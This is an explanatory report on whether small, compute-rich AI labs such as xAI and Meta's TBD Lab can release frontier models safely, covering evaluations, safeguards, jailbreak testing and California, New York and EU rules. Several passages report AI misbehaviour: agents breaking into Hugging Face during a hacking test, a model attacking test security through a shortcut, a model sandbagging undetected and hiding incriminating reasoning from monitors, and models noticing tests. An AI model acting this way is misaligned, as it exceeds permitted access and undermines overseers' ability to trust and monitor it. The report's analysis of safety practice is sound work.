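# Can a small AI lab with abundant computing power release frontier models quickly and safely?

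## What is a small, compute-rich AI lab?

A small, compute-rich AI lab is an AI developer that gives very large computing resources to comparatively few researchers. The best-known examples are xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which now belongs to the rocket maker SpaceX, and the core group of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Mark Zuckerberg created in 2025 inside Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Both set out to build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at release. These models can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, so developers test the models before release and restrict what users can do with them. That work takes skilled people and time as well as computing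 power, and a small, compute-rich lab may lack the people and time.

### What compute does

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which the largest developers install by the hundred thousand. In the first, long stage of training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, rates reinforcement learning as the most important way to improve models today. Preparing for it also uses chips, because developers can only learn whether a new task is too easy or too hard by having a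 model try it many times.

Research also needs chips. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher trains one model with the change and one without, then compares them. Often the idea doesn't work. With more chips, the same researcher can test more ideas in a week, or test them on larger models, whose results are a better guide to the final product.

Compute per researcher is a lab's research computing power divided by the number of its research staff. For example, a lab with 50 researchers and 100,000 chips would have 2,000 chips per researcher. A rival with 2,000 researchers and 400,000 chips would have four times as many chips in total but only 200 per researcher, a tenth as many.

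Compute per researcher is a rough measure. One big training run can occupy most of a lab's chips for weeks, regardless of the average share per researcher. Chips used to serve customers are not available for research, and a new chip does far more than one from three years earlier. A high ratio is also not good in itself, because a lab that dismisses half of its researchers doubles its ratio without gaining any compute.

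### Terms for safety work

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields. A tester might ask the model for help with the hard steps of growing a pathogen, or give it a practice network and see whether it can break in. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions when it has the chance. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other, because a model may be able to do something dangerous but reliably decline, or may be too weak to do much harm but still lie about its work. In red teaming, people or software try to make a model fail or cause harm.

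Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model in use. Some are built into the model, such as trained refusals. Others operate outside it, such as filters on requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for misuse. A developer can also limit harm by releasing the model in stages, first to a small group and then more widely as evidence comes in.

Much of this happens out of public view, and outsiders follow it mainly through documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results matter and what it does about them. A system card, which some companies call a model card or a safety report, accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can use the two to compare what a developer promised with what it reports having done for a given release.

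### The case for small teams

Zuckerberg has argued for small research teams since mid-2025. On a July earnings call (Meta, 2025), he said that hundreds or thousands of people can improve the systems that rank Instagram posts and choose advertisements, because each can run a separate test without understanding the whole system. For research on superintelligence, his term for AI that surpasses people, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". This is probably because the parts of a frontier model depend on one another. A change in the training text can alter what reinforcement learning achieves months later, and someone who knows only one of the two stages will not anticipate the effect.

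Two months later, in an interview in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Zuckerberg also criticized hierarchy because people who move into management soon lose their technical skills. He had stopped setting deadlines because he thought competitive researchers put enough pressure on themselves. He thought the job needed 50 to 100 people, not many hundreds, according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg said there are very few 'seats on the boat'*.

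Zuckerberg said in a July 2025 interview quoted by AI News (2025) that having the most compute per researcher was an advantage "not just for doing the work, but for attracting the best people". At a lab where chips are scarce, researchers compete with colleagues for time on them. The Information, which conducted the interview, made a comparison with OpenAI, where the supply of chips sometimes limits work on new models. It also reported that even extraordinary pay for top researchers is small compared with the cost of data centres. If a company has already decided to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips, hiring a few dozen people at almost any salary adds little to its total spending.

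By 2026 Zuckerberg had another reason, AI itself. He told investors in January that one very talented person could now do work that once took a big team, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, and that the heaviest users of AI tools had raised theirs by 80% in a year. Those are real gains, but they cover engineers across Meta, and a 30% rise is far from enough for one person to replace a team. *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that in June he suggested one or two dozen elite researchers could produce a major advance. He was speaking on a podcast episode about Biohub, the biomedical research organisation that he and Priscilla Chan fund, so the remark is weaker evidence of what he thinks a frontier model needs.

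Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI before Zuckerberg hired him as Meta's chief AI officer, acted on much the same view. Fortune (August 2025) described him as trying to rein in a sprawling operation of thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers, and losing some executives and at least one whole team in the process.

However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, which found that, past a certain point, adding star performers made results slightly worse. The study covered stock analysts, so its finding may not apply to AI researchers. The need for data is a more serious difficulty. Kan and colleagues list data, talent and compute as the three ingredients of a frontier model, and producing the data now takes a great deal of labour. Good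 reinforcement-learning tasks are so hard to write that one supplier expects a software engineer earning more than $400,000 a year to finish about one a week. The few dozen people who understand the whole model therefore depend on thousands of others. In May 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to this work full time.

Zuckerberg's argument is also about discovery, which is a different job from safety testing. An expert on viruses can judge a model's advice about viruses without knowing how it was trained, while a specialist in hospital networks works on another test. This looks much more like his description of Instagram, where many people run separate tests, than his description of frontier research. So even if he is right about how to build a model, a group of the same size may not be able to check one. On the same July 2025 call, he said superintelligence would bring "a whole different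 set of safety concerns", but he was explaining why Meta might not publish all its models, not discussing team size.

### xAI

On compute, xAI fits the description well, based on figures in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share offering. At its first site, Colossus, xAI brought about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips into service in 122 days. At Colossus II, it started up about 110,000 of the newer GB200 chips in 91 days, and then 110,000 GB300 chips in 64 days. These three clusters total about 320,000 chips and 560 megawatts, a little over half of the roughly one gigawatt that SpaceX reports for the two sites together. Capital spending in SpaceX's AI segment was $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

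SpaceX explains its advantage differently from Zuckerberg. It names chips, data centres and electricity as the key constraints on AI, and argues that owning them lets it "train and iterate our frontier models at high velocity". It writes much less about talent. In the prospectus, it also describes a company-wide method, known internally as "The Algorithm", whose first steps are "making the requirements less dumb, deleting unnecessary processes or parts". The method may have worked well for rockets, because a test flight soon shows whether engineers have removed a part they needed. With AI models, the same method could lead a lab to cut safety tests before release, and the harm from that may take much longer to appear. The method alone doesn't show how xAI has tested Grok, its family of models.

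It is harder to tell how many people share these chips, because the clearest figures are for departures. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, and The Next Web (2026) reported that all of Musk's co-founders had left by the end of March. Fortune (2026) reported in March that about a dozen senior engineers had also left. Musk conceded that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. Wayt later reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on Grok had left since the acquisition. xAI could lose that many people and keep operating, so it was larger than the group Zuckerberg had in mind. The departures did raise its compute per researcher, though not by design.

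xAI is an awkward example for two more reasons. It is now part of SpaceX, a large public company that has also bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, and much of its compute serves other developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes directly with xAI, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Kan and colleagues put the combined sales to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. SpaceX's AI revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion by the third quarter of 2026, exceeding revenue from its Starlink satellite internet business. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases, Cursor and Grok among the causes. Grok's researchers and testers can't use the chips that Anthropic rents, so dividing SpaceX's total compute by xAI's staff would overstate how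 much compute the lab has per person.

### Meta's core group

TBD Lab, the group inside Meta, is closer to the ideal in size. It had about 50 members in September 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, which is about as many as the smaller lab in the calculation above. A reporter for Sources who walked through its office that month saw a couple of dozen researchers. Zuckerberg told the reporter that Meta was "way higher on compute per researcher than any other lab", but didn't give a figure.

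The claim is plausible. In July 2026, Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year. Meta was then building five data-centre campuses, each of at least a gigawatt. Meta uses part of its compute to recommend posts and generate advertisements. But even when Kan and colleagues counted only the sites they could assign to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its training compute was comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If TBD Lab still had close to 50 people, it would have a very large amount of compute per person.

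Meta is a poor example of a small lab because TBD Lab's 50 people have a large company around them. TBD Lab is one of four AI teams, alongside others for products, infrastructure and longer-term research. Meta's (2026) earnings call reported that the company had more than 75,000 employees at the end of June 2026, including most of the roughly 8,000 affected by layoffs in May, and made capital investments of $31.1 billion that quarter. A start-up of 50 that needs a lawyer, a security team or a child safety specialist has to find one, whereas TBD Lab can ask for help within Meta. TBD Lab also started with testing experience, since Wang brought some of the best people from Scale AI's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, according to Kan and colleagues. Good testing at Meta would therefore be only partial evidence that a small lab can test its models well, and a shortage of staff would be a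 poor excuse for bad testing.

The group was not fast at first either. Meta announced the new organisation in June 2025 and released its first model, Muse Spark, ten months later, in April 2026. The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, followed in July.

### The question

Whether a few dozen people can build a frontier model is therefore only part of the question. The other part is whether a lab with few researchers relative to its compute can do the safety work each model needs while releasing a new frontier model every few weeks or months.

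A model's dangers depend on what it can do and who can use it, not on how many people built it. A lab of 50 people therefore has to run as many tests as a lab of 2,000, and repeat at least some of them for every release. But software can now run many of these tests, attack a model thousands of times overnight and analyze the results, using the compute that such a lab has in abundance. Whether the lab can release frontier models quickly and safely depends on how much of the work compute can take over, and on whether its staff have enough time to do the rest before the next model is ready.

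## What safety work does a new frontier model need before release?

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer has to find out what harm the model could do, reduce that harm, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that companies' safety frameworks share many methods and mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that act on their own. The companies differ in how often they test, which results lead them to act, and what they then do.

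Hacking is a useful example to follow through the whole process because OpenAI described its tests of GPT-6 Astra in detail. Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical", its highest level, for hacking ability. OpenAI is much larger than a lab of 50 people, so the case shows how much work there is but doesn't show whether a small lab could do it.

### Describing the threats and setting limits

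The work starts with a written account of how a model could contribute to a disaster. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* works backwards from outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as a model finding and exploiting serious flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or heavy financial losses. It then describes a more specific scenario in which the model finds flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, for much less money or time than anyone would need without frontier AI. From this scenario, Meta derives a test of whether the model can reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.

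Security specialists identify how a model could be misused for hacking, and biologists do the same for pathogens. For some threats, Meta also needs government officials, who know things its staff do not. A lab that skips this step can still run tests, but it won't know what the scores mean. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. It also finds that company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less attention to how people will use it, although the same model is more dangerous with internet access and hacking tools than in a plain chat window.

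Next, the developer decides which test results will require action. This is usually an if-then commitment to take certain measures before release if the model can do a certain thing. Senior staff have to make this decision before the tests, because a launch date has usually been set by the time the results arrive, and a team with a launch date can find reasons to discount a bad score.

Meta tests a model's hacking ability in two stages. Testers first give the model simple exercises, each with a single target and few defences, and allow ten tries at each. If the success rate in any category reaches 75%, Meta provisionally rates the model high risk and will not release it in that form until testers have finished harder exercises. These involve large real programs and networks of many machines with ordinary defences. The high rating stands if, for example, the model gets through one company-sized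 network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

The first limit is stricter than it looks because it allows ten tries. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving an exercise on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%.

By contrast, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets no numerical limit for hacking. Outside testers had found xAI's models worse at hacking than a human professional, so xAI relied on training them to refuse clearly criminal requests. That may have been reasonable for those models, but xAI did not say which test result would make it do more, which a limit is supposed to settle in advance.

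A company can also change its limits. Under the 2025 version of its framework, Meta would not release a model rated high risk and would stop work on one rated critical. Since April 2026, Meta may go ahead in both cases once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta also lowered the threshold for these ratings, so that a model generally needs only to contribute substantially to a threat scenario rather than be essential to one. More models should therefore require action, though the action is less strict than before.

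### Testing what the model can do

A low score on a test of a model's dangerous abilities means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. If a model fails to break into a practice network, the testers know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and number of attempts they gave it. A criminal may have better tools and more patience. Ziosi and colleagues found that testers often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and poorer tools than its later users will have.

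Testing only the finished product is the most basic mistake. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests may score close to zero on a hacking test even if it has the skill, and attackers regularly find ways around refusals. Meta therefore plans to test versions without refusal training where needed. Its engineers can also train the model further on relevant tasks, and they give it suitable software tools and let it work until its results stop improving. They then read the records of failed attempts to check whether the model failed because of something an attacker could easily fix.

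A high score can mislead too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can take advantage of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Finally, specialists set Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

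Determining whether Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability took time, even at a lab as large as OpenAI. On 10 August, OpenAI could not rule this out, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level. For a lab that releases a model every month, those three weeks would be most of the time between releases.

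Tests like these measure the model alone, but the threat is usually a person using a model. Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by running an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another uses only existing tools. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies investigate this too little, including for hacking. Realistic studies are slow and expensive, and they need many qualified participants. Without them, a developer may not know whether a model that can solve hard exercises would also turn a beginner into a dangerous hacker.

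### Testing how the model behaves

A capable model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had seen AI agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Alignment tests check for such behaviour in a setting where it can do no damage.

OpenAI left a shortcut open in the hardest ExploitGym tasks, so that a model could attack the security systems around the test instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

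It is hard to know how reassuring this is. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. When researchers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without detection. It was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which is one of the main inputs to OpenAI's monitoring software. And OpenAI had concentrated its alignment training on respect for security limits, so the perfect score in the shortcut test is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

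Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in all settings. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside critique, goes further and questions whether the evidence justifies several of the card's claims about alignment.

This work needs researchers who can design realistic scenarios that might tempt the model to misbehave, then read what it did. They learn how the model tends to misbehave and how often. A lab that skips this work will probably discover these problems through an incident.

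### Building safeguards and attacking them

Once the developer knows what a model can do, engineers build safeguards to match, and other people try to break them. Astra has several layers of safeguards, so an attack that gets past one should meet another. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, and separate software screens conversations for abuse. Accounts that look risky face stricter refusals, and investigators look for misuse afterwards.

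Testers then attack the layers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In its hacking tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of these prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once nearly six times in ten.

Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers would stop some of them. Still, the calculation shows why a single refusal rate is not enough. OpenAI also uses automated attackers that adjust their approach after each answer, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

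No developer has solved the problem of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Stronger safeguards also hinder honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including network defense.

Safety testers need the version the public will get, with the same filters and settings. A late round of training to make a model more helpful can weaken its refusals, and a filter that worked on the last model may miss things the new one can do. If nobody attacks the final version before release, users will be the first to find any way around its safeguards, and they may share it online.

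### Protecting the model inside the company

Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model without filters and train away its refusals. Security engineers therefore have to protect the weights as soon as the model might be dangerous, which can be long before training ends. OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them. xAI says its security is good enough to stop a motivated thief who is not working for a government.

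Developers often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this, and that some researchers suspect there are often no real rules. The Hugging Face break-in shows why this matters, because it happened during a test rather than through a customer's use of a product. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time, which were not applied in the test, would have prevented it.

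Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting a major one on 28 August. A new Astra model must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and at first they can use it only under restrictions. Software monitors the model whenever it uses tools and alerts people who can stop the work. Monitored internal use gives the developer a record of how the model behaves in real work, which is better evidence than most tests. It may matter even more at a small lab, where AI agents have to do work that no one is available to do.

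### Deciding, publishing and monitoring

Someone then has to decide from the results whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve the model. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who is also responsible for building the models, so this is not an independent check, but it makes a named person responsible for the decision. Without one, a model tends to be released on its launch date because nobody had the job of stopping it.

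OpenAI chose a staged release for Astra. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users could get help with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked them from using the model to create programs that exploit those flaws. A small group of testers got more access, and OpenAI planned to extend this to trusted defenders later. This is sensible for a model with both good and bad uses, because it gives dangerous abilities to the people most likely to need them for good reasons without giving them to everyone.

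The timing is less reassuring. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release and that a new wave of red teaming was under way. It released the model two days later. OpenAI reported that new rounds of automated attacks had confirmed its improvements. That may well be true, but a company that has already announced its conclusion has a strong reason to interpret the last results favourably.

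Evaluators and safety staff then write the system card from the test results, and it should include the bad results. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release and has since corrected it, including some health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Outsiders can only question results they can see, which is a good argument for publishing early. If the card comes out weeks late, businesses have already built the model into their products. Meta promises a report "in a timely manner" for each major release, whereas xAI says only that it may publish its results.

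After release, users will try things that no tester thought of, and a lab that does not monitor its model will hear about misuse from victims or the press. OpenAI has people on call at all hours to deal with new jailbreaks. It also has software that checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and that can stop it. The monitors need the power to block an account, switch off a feature or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much of that power because it cannot recall the copies.

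### How safe is safe enough?

Developers can complete all of these steps and still disagree about whether to release a model. Other dangerous industries use numerical limits on the probability of harm. In American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues explain, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight, and the regulator, not the company, sets that limit. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

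AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do. This is reasonable because they can measure ability before release, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. A figure such as one in a billion would be a guess, and people might trust it too much because it looks precise.

However, a model's abilities are only part of its risk. The harm from a model that can break into hospital networks also depends on how many people want to attack hospitals, whether they can get the model to help, and how well hospitals defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability limits often leave out these factors, which makes it hard to say how strong safeguards should be. They describe a method from Murray and colleagues that tries to address this. Researchers divide an attack into steps, estimate each step's chance of success without AI, and use test scores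 to estimate how much a model changes that chance. Researchers have applied the method to nine hacking risks, but it still depends on many uncertain estimates.

The safety thresholds that companies do publish are hard to justify in terms of harm, and neither xAI nor Meta explains how its figures relate to the chance of a disaster. xAI will accept a model that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and that is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Meta's illustrative threshold for biological weapons is a safe response to at least 80% of dangerous questions, and to at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. This would allow up to 60% of the jailbreak attempts to succeed, though Meta says it may require more of a more dangerous model.

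Another approach is to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that of models already available. This makes some sense, since holding back a model does little good if criminals can use an equally capable one. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If a lab released a model every month and each was 5% riskier than the one before, the risk would be 80% higher after a year. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could rise this way without anyone noticing, especially if companies compare themselves with one another.

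Experts also disagree about how a developer should defend its decision. Many in government, industry and research favour a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer making one has to state its assumptions, which others can then challenge. But engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies whose dangers they understood. A well-argued case for a new model may miss the danger that matters and still persuade people that the model is safe.

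For now, the developer sets its own limit, tests its own model and judges the result. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate that judgement before release.

### Six conditions for adequate practice

Because experts do not agree on an acceptable level of risk, it is easier to judge how a developer reached its decision than whether the decision was right. The following six conditions are an original synthesis of the practices and weaknesses described above, and no official body has adopted them as a standard. A developer's safety practice is adequate if it meets all six:

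1. It finishes its planned tests before it decides to release the model. Otherwise, the results cannot affect the decision.
2. It tests the safeguards on the version that it will release, with the same filters and settings.
3. A named person or body has the power to stop the release.
4. It publishes the results when it releases the model, including the unfavourable ones.
5. Outsiders check at least some of the work.
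6. It monitors the model in use, and the people responsible can restrict or withdraw it.

A lab could meet all these minimum conditions and still release a dangerous model, so some experts would ask for more. Researchers have proposed limits based on the probability and severity of harm, which the public would help set. The European Union's code of practice calls for a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the model improves after testing. Others want outside assessors to have access to a model's inner workings and a legal right to publish what they find.

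## Which laws and commitments apply to a small lab?

No law yet requires all six conditions, but governments require parts of them, and companies have voluntarily promised other parts. Whether the main laws apply to a developer depends on how much compute it used to train a model and, in the United States, on its revenue, regardless of how many researchers it has. Voluntary agreements cover only the companies that sign them.

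A small lab with a lot of chips will easily exceed the compute thresholds. California and New York both set theirs at 10^26 operations, the total number of calculations in training. If the lab from the earlier example, with 50 researchers and 100,000 chips, used Nvidia H100s, each chip could perform about 10^15 operations a second. A large training run might achieve 40% of that, so the whole cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 29 days. It would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in about three days. The lab might not meet the revenue test, however, because a new lab can spend billions of dollars on chips before it has sold anything.

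### California's SB 53

California's law followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened experts to advise on a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The resulting law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

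Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab can't avoid the law by releasing a series of small improvements to one big model.

Every frontier developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A developer could write it in an afternoon because it doesn't have to mention safety tests.

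The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so it doesn't apply at a lab that gives no one that job. California's general whistleblower law still does.

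Most of the safety duties fall on large frontier developers. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

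Only large developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment spent about $1 million on capital investments every 17 minutes.

An independent lab with little revenue would therefore have only the lighter duties, however dangerous its model, and would face no civil penalty for neglecting them. Money from investors is not revenue, and an investor counts as an affiliate only if it controls the lab. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab that first earned more than $500 million in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. If it released a model every month, it could release about a dozen before then. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that California may need further legislation. The state's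 Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions.

xAI can't benefit from this gap. A company is an affiliate if it controls the developer, if the developer controls it, or if both have the same controlling owner, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total. It probably counted even before the acquisition, because Musk controlled both companies. Meta's lab isn't a separate company at all. The developer is Meta, whose revenue is hundreds of times the threshold.

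In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the state's most prominent case against an AI developer. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case doesn't appear to rest mainly on SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair-competition claim can borrow violations of other laws, but it fits the incident poorly. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many serious break-ins would meet neither description.

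The suit matters to small labs because the older laws have no revenue threshold. They also apply to what a company does before release, when most of SB 53's reporting duties have not yet begun. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A lab of 50 people with the same record could face a similar suit.

### New York's RAISE Act

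New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally used compute to decide which developers were large. A lab that spent heavily on training could have faced the full set of duties before it had any customers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, uses the same $500 million revenue test as California. An independent lab with few sales now gets the lighter treatment in both states, while xAI and Meta are large developers in both.

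The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. It removed the original bill's ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the provision most likely to stop a release.

The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. All frontier developers must publish a basic report before or at release, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A lab with no one on call could find this the hardest duty in the law to meet.

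New York will begin enforcing the Act on 1 January 2027, so its penalties did not yet apply in December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. The department, which already supervises banks and insurers, could demand much more detail than the statute does.

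The federal government has tried to limit state laws like these. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", Davis Wright Tremaine reported. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. New York amended its law three months after the order, and California sued OpenAI eleven months after it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

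### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models that companies put on the European market, wherever their researchers work. Developers must generally keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model information about it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of its compute, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. The developer of such a model must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including by attacking it. The developer must also notify the European Commission within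 two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release.

The EU's heavier duties don't depend on revenue, so an independent lab that escapes California's would still face them in Europe. The Act does call for simpler ways for small firms to comply, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide from July 2025, lets them ask the AI Office for support. The EU generally defines a small or medium-sized firm as one with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A lab with 50 researchers and hardly any sales could qualify even if it owned billions of euros' worth of chips. This relief affects how the lab documents and demonstrates its work, but the lab would still have to test the model. xAI and Meta's lab wouldn't qualify, because their parent companies' staff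 and finances count too.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. By the day of release, it must give the AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards, or an interim version followed by the full report within 15 business days. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. It suggests that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is adequate for most evaluations, so a lab releasing a model every month would have to test each one while building the next.

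OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the most relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be billions of euros. A lab with no revenue could still be fined €15 million, many times the largest penalty for a single violation in California. By December, the Commission had held this power for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will enforce the rules.

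### Commitments by signature

Companies had made international promises about frontier safety before any of these laws applied. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and Meta, agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies as of March 2025. The promises therefore led some companies to publish, but not all, and those that didn't faced no penalty beyond criticism.

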